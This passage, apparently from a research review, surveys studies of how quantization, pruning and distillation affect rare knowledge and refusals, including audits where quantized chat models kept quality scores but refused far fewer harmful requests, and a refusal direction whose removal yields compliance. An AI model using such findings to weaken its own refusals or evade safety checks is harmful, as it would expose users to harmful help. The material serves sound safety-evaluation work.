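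Zhao and colleagues found that matching a layer's original output more closely on average can make a compressed model's predictions worse. They quantized Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 3 bits with AWQ, then altered the weights of one layer at a time to reduce its reconstruction loss further. In 18 of 32 cases, the model's perplexity rose on the calibration text itself. Neglect of rare inputs can't be the only reason, since the loss and the perplexity were measured on the same text.

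Their alternative, Distributionally Robust Quantization, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\widehat{W}) + \alpha\,\max_{u^\top C u = 1} \lVert (\widehat{W} - W)\,u \rVert^2$$

The second term is the largest output error that any pattern of inputs $u$ can cause, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The matrix $C$ allows larger values for patterns that stayed small in the calibration text, so errors on those patterns are no longer negligible in the objective. In one example, the method gave a slightly higher calibration loss but lowered perplexity on other web text by 0.32%, whereas reducing the calibration loss further increased that perplexity by 0.69%. These figures measure average performance, not whether any rare knowledge survived.

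### Pruned image classifiers

Long before these studies, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether the small loss of accuracy from compression is spread evenly. Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from scratch, removing the smallest weights during training. They also quantized networks after training.

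"What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?" compares the label that uncompressed networks predicted most often for each test image with the label that compressed networks predicted most often. If the two differ, it calls the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. It also counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | PIEs |
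|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than a point, but the change in accuracy for 170 classes differed significantly from the average change. Relative to that average, the classes that did worse typically fell much further than the others rose. At 90% sparsity, about one test image in ten was a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE), an image for which the pruned models' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned models.

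The counts for mild compression need some caution. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance, which is close to the 58 that passed with 16-bit numbers. That format hardly changed accuracy, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs. On many of these images, the networks were probably split almost evenly between two labels, so a tiny disturbance changed which label came out ahead.

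Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression harms accuracy on the "long-tail of less frequent instances". An uncompressed network classified only 40% of the PIEs correctly, against 77% of all test images, but images can be difficult without being rare. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged that 20% of the PIEs had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images. They also judged that 59% of the PIEs showed several objects, against 40% of the others, and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, against 9%.

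A network's uncertainty doesn't separate rare images from mislabeled ones either. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained networks on sets of images in which 20% were unusual and another 20% had random labels. By the end of ordinary training, the networks gave similarly low probabilities to the assigned labels in both groups. The probabilities diverged only when the researchers added flipped and cropped versions of the images, which helped the networks learn the unusual ones.

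Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, measured rarity directly, using medical images. Their chest X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no finding and only 88 with pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest. A second dataset covered eight kinds of skin lesion, with between 203 and 10,944 training images each. They trained two network designs without giving rare conditions extra weight, then pruned the networks with four methods at sparsities of up to 95%.

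Khalid and colleagues scored each condition by average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images that show the condition above images that don't. With all four pruning methods, rarer conditions generally lost 20% of their score at lower sparsities than common ones did, and they had lost more by 95% sparsity. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network stores common conditions in many overlapping ways and rare ones in few, so pruning is more likely to remove something a rare condition depends on.

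Part of the pattern may come from the metric, average precision. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of images with the label, which in the X-ray test set was 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for the rarest condition. Suppose a network scores 0.70 on the first and 0.10 on the second before pruning, and pruning reduces both to chance. The score then falls by 46% for the common class and 97% for the rare one, even though the network has lost all ability to recognize either.

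### Popular and obscure facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) mostly found that compression damaged language models' knowledge of obscure people and places less than their knowledge of popular ones, the reverse of the pattern in images. They applied 11 methods of quantization and pruning, at various strengths, to three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested the models on about 14,000 factual questions from the PopQA test, which they had sorted into popular, middle and obscure thirds by views of each subject's Wikipedia page.

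The original models did much better on popular facts, by about 30 percentage points. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues used relative retention, which is a group's accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before. This can rank the groups differently from a count of the points they lost, as two invented cases show:

| | Popular facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before compression | 45% | 15% |
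| Case A: accuracy after | 36% | 9% |
| Case A: points lost | 9 | 6 |
| Case A: relative retention | 80% | 60% |
| Case B: accuracy after | 36% | 13.5% |
| Case B: points lost | 9 | 1.5 |
| Case B: relative retention | 80% | 90% |

In case A, accuracy falls by more points on popular facts, but the model loses a larger share of the obscure facts it could answer before compression. In case B, accuracy falls more on popular facts by both measures, although the compressed model still answers them correctly far more often than obscure ones.

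The PopQA results mostly resembled case B. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, obscure facts had higher relative retention than popular ones. The differences were small for the standard 4-bit methods, where each group stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the model's overall retention. They were much larger for pruning, where removing half of the individual weights left retention of obscure facts 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure. However, the 105 combinations share three models and one set of questions, so they are far from 105 independent tests.

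The pattern was weaker on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, which has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. Obscure facts had higher retention than popular facts in 82 of 105 combinations, but popular facts fell below the model's overall retention in only 49. Popular facts still had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks in most settings where the model remained usable.

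Even mild compression changed many individual answers. Of the PopQA answers that had been correct, 22 to 35% became wrong after 4-bit GPTQ quantization, 30% pruning with Wanda, or removal of 5% of layers with ShortGPT. Accuracy falls by less than this if other answers change from wrong to right.

Perplexity gave some warning of such losses, although Wu and colleagues describe them as hard to see in aggregate numbers. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.13 to 8.45 with 4-bit GPTQ, to 9.29 with Wanda and to 9.89 with ShortGPT. The smallest of these increases adds 0.17 nats to the average loss, hundreds of times as much as losing a refusal that begins once in 10,000 tokens would add. A developer could see from perplexity that compression had affected the model, but not which answers had changed.

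The compressed models often gave their new wrong answers with moderate confidence. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, so an answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6. They then adjusted the scores on a fifth of the questions so that confidence matched the share of correct answers. On facts the models had lost, median confidence was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This isn't extreme overconfidence, since answers with an adjusted confidence of 0.5 should be right about half the time, but users could not rely on low confidence to tell them that a model had lost a fact.

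Heavier compression didn't always make the models less confident. Confidence in the lost facts fell to nearly zero with 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ, but stayed around 0.4 with 2-bit OmniQuant, even though accuracy had collapsed. The usual measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can look good for a model that gets almost everything wrong, because the gap is small when both are close to zero.

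### Rare words that small models can no longer define

Smaller language models did lose rare knowledge first when compressed. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters in GGUF, a file format people commonly use to run models on their own computers. Each model came in several downloadable versions, or builds, the smallest of which usually stored about 2.6 bits per weight.

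The researchers chose 429 rare English words and asked each model to write three sentences that included the word and, separately, to define it. A program compared the definitions with lists of synonyms, and two other language models graded all the definitions to check the program's results.

At full precision, the model Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its smallest build did not recognize the word and suggested it was a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use "dirge" in sentences, that build still included it in every one, as in "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Over the whole word list, its success at including the words fell by 2% and its correct definitions fell by 44%.

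At the strongest compression tested, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of their correct definitions. Most models with more than about 3 billion parameters lost far less, although three builds with 3 to 4 billion parameters stopped working altogether. None of the main models with 1 billion or more parameters showed a significant loss in their standard 4-bit builds.

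The first task is easier than the second because the model only has to copy a word from the prompt, and nobody checked whether it used the word properly. Comparing definitions of rare words with definitions of common words gives better evidence about rarity. The smallest Granite build lost 44% of its rare-word definitions and 12% of its common-word definitions. Among the rare words defined correctly before compression, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. Six of the seven small models with a 2.6-bit build showed a significant trend of this kind.

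Perplexity rose along with the damage. Across nine builds at the lowest precision, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions was 0.96, but this did not give a usable threshold:

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Correct definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Unsloth build) | 93.7% | 43.6% |

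A perplexity limit low enough to reject the damaged Granite build with any margin would also reject the Qwen build, which had kept nearly all its definitions. The average loss rose substantially, since a 47.6% rise in perplexity adds 0.39 nats, but it combined the loss of definitions with every other kind of damage. Perplexity did reveal a build that no longer worked, rising from 9 to 21,797.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the models could still write the words because GGUF stores the parts nearest the input and output more precisely than the middle parts, which a model needs to construct meaning. They did not examine the weights to check this.

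### Why the results differ

Model size can explain much of the difference between the findings on facts and words. Wu and colleagues tested models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, a size at which Singh and colleagues also found little loss of rare words. The studies also define rarity differently. Page views measure how many people look up a subject, which only roughly indicates how often it appears in training text.

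Size can't explain everything, because other results from language models suggest that rare knowledge is more easily lost. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compared a test of broad academic knowledge with one of detailed knowledge about particular roles. Models usually kept more of their original score on the academic test, by a small margin after quantization and a larger one after pruning. But the tests differ in more than the rarity of their facts, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one test.

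The results for images and facts might also differ because only some of the networks were trained further after pruning. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, so their networks kept minimizing the average loss with fewer and fewer weights. Similarly, in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, networks that couldn't fit everything did worst on rare groups. Wu and colleagues did no further training after pruning. But two of the four methods in the medical study also involved no retraining, and performance still fell more on rare conditions, so retraining can't be the whole explanation.

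Low starting accuracy could make obscure facts seem to survive compression better than they do. Some PopQA questions, such as which sport a person plays, have few likely answers, so a model can guess correctly without knowing anything about the person. If such guesses add 10 percentage points to accuracy on both popular and obscure facts, and compression removes half of the model's real knowledge without affecting its guesses, accuracy on popular facts would fall from 45% to 27.5%, which is 61% of its original value. Accuracy on obscure facts would fall from 15% to 12.5%, which is 83% of its original value, even though the model lost the same share of real knowledge in both groups.

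This probably isn't the full explanation either. Before compression, Llama's accuracy on PopQA was about as low for the middle group as for the obscure group. But when ShortGPT removed 5% of its layers, the model lost 38 to 40% of its correct answers on both middle and popular facts, and only 19% on obscure ones. Guessing would explain this difference only if guesses made up a much larger share of the correct answers on obscure facts than on middle ones.

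Measured retention also depends on the type of test. *UniComp* (2026) found that after pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. A model that has forgotten an answer can still guess it correctly on a multiple-choice test, which raises its measured retention. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) checks whether a model still gets the same questions right as its precision falls. This method would catch changes that cancel out in the total score, but it would still count a lucky guess as knowledge.

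Rarity may matter mainly because models tend to be less confident about rare things. In experiments on social bias by Hua and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, quantization changed a model's least confident answers three to eleven times as often as its confident ones. This explanation would fit the PIEs, which were already hard for uncompressed networks, and probably the rare words too. It fits the popular facts less well, unless the original models had only narrowly preferred many of their correct answers. The confidence figures from Wu and colleagues describe the models after compression, so they can't show whether that was the case.

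## Quantized chat models that keep their quality scores but refuse less

A quantized chat model can still answer ordinary questions well while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found nine such cases among small open models. Kadadekar did not measure perplexity, which may be a better warning sign than the quality scores were. In other tests that measured both perplexity and refusals on eleven models, every large drop in refusals came with a clear rise in perplexity.

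### Nine hidden dangers

Kadadekar's audit covers six models: Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. It has 51 rows, each pairing one model with one format. Six are baselines, usually the 16-bit original, and the other 45 are quantized versions. The GGUF versions run from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. The AWQ and GPTQ versions use 4 bits.

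Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality through tasks such as summarization, question answering and coding. BERTScore compares the meaning of the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures how many words the two share in the same order, and a third score measures coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety, including harmful requests from the standard AdvBench set, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), and questions that invite common falsehoods or test for social bias.

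A version counts as a hidden danger if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. In a near case, quality falls by up to 5 points. Nine versions met the rule, and one was a near case.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
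| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers. None of the versions in the milder GGUF formats, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, were hidden dangers, and their refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points when a language model judged the replies. One of the six Q4_K_M versions still failed the audit's other checks.

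Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits per weight, so the number of bits can't explain the difference between them. One possible cause is the calibration text that AWQ and GPTQ use. If it contains no dangerous requests, errors that affect refusals may look harmless. Kadadekar did not vary the text, so this is untested. The formats also ran in different programs, which may explain some of the difference.

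A careful developer might have noticed the worst cases. A rise of 8 points in BERTScore is strange for a compressed model and suggests that the style of its answers had changed a good deal. The hidden-danger rule counts only falls in quality, but a developer who investigated any change of more than 2 points, up or down, would have caught four of the nine cases, including the three with the largest loss of refusals.

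Kadadekar checked whether quality and safety moved together across the versions of each model. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusals in three models and negatively in the other three. This counts against using one quality threshold for every model. It is weaker evidence that the relationship really differs between models, because each correlation rests on only a handful of versions, and if positive and negative signs were equally likely by chance, six models would show a mix of both 31 times in 32.

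### Counting refusals

The audit scores refusals both by matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by using a language model to judge each reply. For Mistral 7B in the Q4_K_M format, the two scores differed by 65 points.

Phrase matching probably exaggerates some of the losses. Kadadekar found that versions with larger losses tended to open their refusals in more varied ways, and a list of phrases can miss a refusal in unusual words. The largest change measured by the judge for any GPTQ version was 51.36 points, against 68.18 in the table above. For Q3_K_S, the judge's largest change was 8.18 points, so the one Q3_K_S case would fall below the 10-point threshold. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses are too big to be explained by missed refusals alone.

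Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. But no person checked the labels, and two language models can make the same mistakes. The audit also provides no direct evidence about models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

Another test of quantized weights found smaller effects. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. The original complied with 14.67%, the AWQ version with 11.00% and a version with plain 4-bit rounding with 19.00%. The quantized versions differed from the original by 11 and 13 requests, so chance could account for either difference. Plain rounding had a clearer effect on willingness to help with deception, which rose from 42.67% to 53.67%. But it also lowered scores on a knowledge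 test by 4.39 points and success on ordinary user requests by 8.33 points, so the damage showed up in quality scores too.

The same researchers found that plain 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance much more, from 56.67% to 77.56%. But 42% of the rounded model's replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, compared with 3% before rounding, so the judge had evidently counted some broken text as compliance. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work by Hong and colleagues in which quantization sometimes strengthened refusal and sometimes left 4-bit versions as trustworthy as the original.

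### Perplexity and refusals on the same models

Unlike perplexity, BERTScore judges text that the model itself has written, so Kadadekar's results don't show whether perplexity would have missed the lost refusals.

Researchers have doubted perplexity as a test of compressed models for some time. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pointed out that work on compression had mostly tried to preserve perplexity, and they also measured toxicity and bias. Compression sometimes made the models' text less toxic but could worsen their social biases. Quantization mostly left bias unchanged, while pruning quickly did damage.

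Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured perplexity and refusals in the same settings for eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They quantized the key-value (KV) cache rather than the weights, rounding its contents to fewer bits. The cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every layer, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again, and it takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. The damage has a different cause than in Kadadekar's work, but the results still show whether perplexity rises when refusals disappear.

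They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and refusals on 520 AdvBench requests. A classifier labeled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The last column below gives the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Bits in cache | Perplexity | Refusal rate | Refusals that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
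| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | 3.71 → 4.09 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 3 | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 6.86 → 62.12 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 3.71 → 9,940.80 | 98.8% → 1.5% | 98.4% |

Mistral 7B's overall refusal rate barely changed after quantization. It refused 328 of the 520 requests before and 322 after. The researchers present it as a silent failure because it lost 15.2% of its original refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%. Those lost refusals amount to about 50 requests, so about 44 others must have changed from compliance to refusal. Mistral originally refused only 63% of the requests, so many of its replies were probably close enough to the line between refusal and compliance that a little noise could change them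 either way. These changes matter to anyone relying on a particular refusal, but the model did not become much more likely overall to help with harmful requests.

In the settings where perplexity rose by less than 12%, no model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell by more than 3.4 points. At 4 bits, the refusal rates of the four largest models, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters, changed by a point or less. Refusal rates fell steeply where perplexity had risen by at least 25%, and often many times over, so checking perplexity would have given some warning of every large loss in these tests.

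The rise in perplexity was a poor guide to how much a model's refusal rate fell. Yi's refusal rate fell 17 points when its perplexity rose 26%, while Gemma's barely fell when its perplexity rose 52%. Llama's perplexity grew nearly fivefold, yet it refused slightly more harmful requests. Its refusals still got worse, because its rate of false refusals on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. A developer who counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed this.

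Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on quantized weights in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. They stored the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) at 4 bits, and reported perplexity alongside accuracy on SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of safety rather than refusals. Their figures for the standard methods mostly show safety scores rising as perplexity falls, although they conclude that the two are decoupled. On Llama 3.1 8B, four methods gave perplexities of 9.22, 8.81, 8.57 and 8.29, with safety scores of 51.6, 54.8, 54.9 and 57.5. Two cruder methods had perplexities above 60 and safety scores below 38.

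The uncompressed models are better evidence that perplexity and safety are decoupled. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench, compared with 50.3 for the pretrained base version, but the base version had lower perplexity (6.14 against 7.23). A developer choosing between them by perplexity alone would release the less safe model.

Perplexity can also improve while a model's internal features change. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B and examined the effect with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each active on only some tokens. Duan compared each feature's activity on the same text before and after rounding. At 7 bits, perplexity fell by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the active features had a correlation with the original below 0.9. None fell below 0.5,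 so the damage to these features was only partial.

Duan did not measure refusals, and the results don't show that the blurred features mattered to safety. After Duan controlled for activation strength, rare features were no more fragile than common ones. The perplexity figures are useful mainly as a measure of noise. Rounding to 8 bits raised perplexity by 2.6%, while the coarser 7-bit rounding lowered it. The 7-bit change is about 0.058 nats, roughly 130 times the effect of losing a refusal that begins once in 10,000 tokens, so a change that size could easily hide the loss. In practice, the damage usually affects other predictions too.

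### A refusal direction that hardly moves

Inside many chat models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the space of activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. To find the direction, researchers subtract the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones:

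$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles) to compare this direction before and after compression. The similarity was at least 0.99 in quantized Llama models but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned ones. They concluded that quantized models are safer because they keep the original refusal mechanism.

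Kadadekar's results contradict that conclusion. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including the Llama 3.2 1B versions whose refusal rates fell by more than 60 points.

The two findings are compatible because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's activation along the refusal direction is above 7. Harmful prompts average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless prompts average 0. The model then refuses about 93% of harmful prompts. If rounding reduces the average for harmful prompts to 6 and changes nothing else, the model refuses only 31% of them. The vector $r$ is 40% shorter but points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity with the original is still 1.

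Kadadekar suggests measuring the length in future work, so nobody yet knows whether this is what happened. The direction could also keep its angle and length while later layers, whose weights are rounded too, respond to it differently. Since $r$ is a difference between averages, it can also stay the same while individual prompts scatter more widely around those averages. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that had kept their refusals, so it doesn't explain the hidden dangers.

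Cosine similarity did not track compliance in the pruned models either. When Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama 2 7B with Wanda, using examples of refusals as calibration text, similarity dropped to 0.35, but compliance with harmful requests rose only from 16% to 17%. Magnitude pruning left almost the same similarity, 0.34, and compliance rose to 60%. The low similarities are also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the most effective direction separately for each model, and in the pruned models it often came from a different layer or token position than in the original.

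Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou offer a geometric reason why rounding might damage refusals more than other behavior. Let $\beta$ be the average strength of the signal in the few dimensions that control refusal, divided by the average over all dimensions, with strength measured as squared size. If rounding adds equal noise everywhere, the signal-to-noise ratios are related by

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \beta\,\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

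With $\beta = 0.01$, the ratio of noise to signal is 100 times as high for the refusal signal as for the activations overall. A few very large values can make this worse by stretching the shared scale. If the scale must cover a range of 15 with 4 bits, the allowed values are 1 apart, and a refusal signal that varies between −0.4 and 0.4 rounds to zero.

This account is plausible, but the researchers suggest values of $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01 because those values would explain their results. The account also concerns a different average from the one in the loss, because a weak signal spread over few dimensions is easy to damage no matter how often dangerous requests appear in the text.

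### Compressing with refusals in view

Compression doesn't have to reduce refusals. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pruned Mistral 7B in a way that raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

The researchers collected safe and unsafe replies that the model had written. They scored each weight much as Wanda does, but using only the tokens in the replies. Weights that scored much higher on unsafe replies than on safe ones were candidates for removal. They pruned one part of the network at a time, ranking versions higher if they still predicted the safe replies well but predicted the unsafe ones badly. They stopped after removing about 3% of all the weights.

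The share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but the model also declined 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Some of the gain in safety therefore came from refusing more requests of all kinds. The side effects were milder in a 12-billion-parameter model, where unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.3% and false refusals rose from 17.7% to 25.3%.

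The pruned and original models had nearly identical losses on the text of the unsafe prompts, even though their refusal rates differed by 37.5 points. They differed on the replies, where the pruned model gave much lower probability to the first token of an unsafe answer. The measure that guided the pruning was also built from average losses, but over a well-chosen set of replies. This was enough to direct the pruning toward a behavior that would barely affect the average loss on ordinary text.

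The choice of calibration text had a similar, smaller effect in Chhabra and Khalili's work. They pruned Llama 3 8B with Wanda, using either ordinary instructions or examples of refusals as calibration text. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 4% with ordinary instructions and stayed at 1% with refusals. When they added text designed to defeat refusals, compliance was 13% and 4%, respectively. The calibration examples and the test requests both came from AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of request.

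They also repaired pruned models by adding some of the original refusal direction back into the weights of one layer. Magnitude pruning had raised the Llama 2 model's compliance with harmful requests from 16% to 60%, and this repair lowered it to about 48%.

For quantized caches, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested which layers and scales mattered most for refusals and protected those. In Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 values its own scale cut the share of flipped refusals from 91.8% to 2.7%. In Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers of the cache at full precision cut that share from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. Without this protection, Qwen's perplexity was about 45,000, so the fix probably restored the model's general performance as well as its refusals.

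*Q-resafe* (2025) instead repairs a model's safety after its weights have been quantized. As Wee and colleagues point out, this takes extra safety data. Their own method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, needs only ordinary text, because it takes its information about safety from the difference between the chat model and its base version. Before rounding, it rescales and rotates the numbers inside the network in ways that leave the full-precision output unchanged, and chooses these adjustments to minimize

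$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_Q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_Q)$$

averaged over the calibration text. Here $p_Q$ is the quantized model's distribution over the next token. The first term pulls it toward the chat model and covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model and covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The second term has to be kept in check, because the formula goes on rewarding lower and lower probabilities for tokens that only the base model favored. In a variant that used the whole vocabulary, setting $\alpha$ to 1 drove perplexity up to 69,031.

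With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the method recovered part of what the best standard method had lost on SafetyBench:

| Model | Chat model, 16-bit | Best standard 4-bit method | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The gain is about half the loss on Llama 3.1 and about a tenth on Qwen2. Some of the gain may be luck, since the score on Llama 3.1 rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, from 58.1 at 0.5 to 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. On Qwen2, the researchers also report fewer successful attacks with AdvBench prompts, which is closer to a test of refusal.

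This work comes closer than the audit to testing the claim about objectives, because it compares several objectives using the same model, calibration text and rounding method. On Llama 3.1, minimizing the KL divergence from the chat model gave a perplexity of 8.28 and a safety score of 58.0. The contrastive objective gave a slightly worse perplexity of 8.41 but a better safety score of 60.1. So the objective affected how much safety the model kept, and the version with the best perplexity was not the safest. The contrastive objective also averages over ordinary text, but it did better by changing what it measured at each token, which suggests that averaging was not the only problem with the standard objectives.

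## What distilled models fail to copy from their teachers

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. Like calibrated compression, it minimizes an error averaged over text, so it could make the student lose a rare behavior and also hide that loss. In 2026, researchers found that students distilled on harmless tasks refused fewer harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data often reduced refusals about as much, which suggests that the lack of harmful requests in the training data mattered more than distillation itself.

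### Three ways to imitate a teacher

In the simplest method, the teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers with the ordinary next-token loss. This works even when the teacher's owner sells access only to its replies. But each answer records only one choice at each position. If a teacher opens with a caveat 1% of the time and writes 50 answers, there is about a 60% chance that none contains the caveat.

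In the second method, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, so the 1% caveat appears in the training signal at every position where it could occur.

Both methods usually train the student on text that it did not write. When the student later makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and errors can build up. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. The student writes an answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. However, this training covers only the kinds of text that the student writes.

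### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The second and third methods need a measure of how far the student's distribution $p_S$ is from the teacher's distribution $p_T$. KL divergence gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The forward divergence weights each token $v$ by the teacher's probability. Training on a very large amount of teacher text also minimizes it. On-policy distillation typically uses the reverse divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability.

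Suppose a teacher opens with a caveat 1% of the time and the student does so 0.01% of the time. With only two outcomes, caveat or no caveat, the forward divergence is $0.01\ln(100) + 0.99\ln(0.99/0.9999)$, or about 0.036 nats. The reverse divergence is only about 0.009 nats, because it weights the caveat term by the student's low probability of giving one. As the student's caveat rate falls to zero, the reverse divergence rises only to about 0.010 nats, while the forward divergence grows without limit.

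| Behavior | Teacher | Student | Forward (nats) | Reverse (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student nearly drops a rare caveat | 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Student adds an unlikely opening | 0.01% | 1% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Student loses a refusal | 99% | 1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Averaging over prompts shrinks all of these figures further. If the choice occurs at one position in 10,000, nearly losing the caveat adds 0.0000036 nats to the average forward divergence and 0.0000009 to the reverse. Losing the refusal adds 0.00045 nats in either direction, the same as in the earlier example with ordinary loss. The direction of the divergence therefore matters considerably for rare outputs, but hardly at all for a refusal that the teacher nearly always gives.

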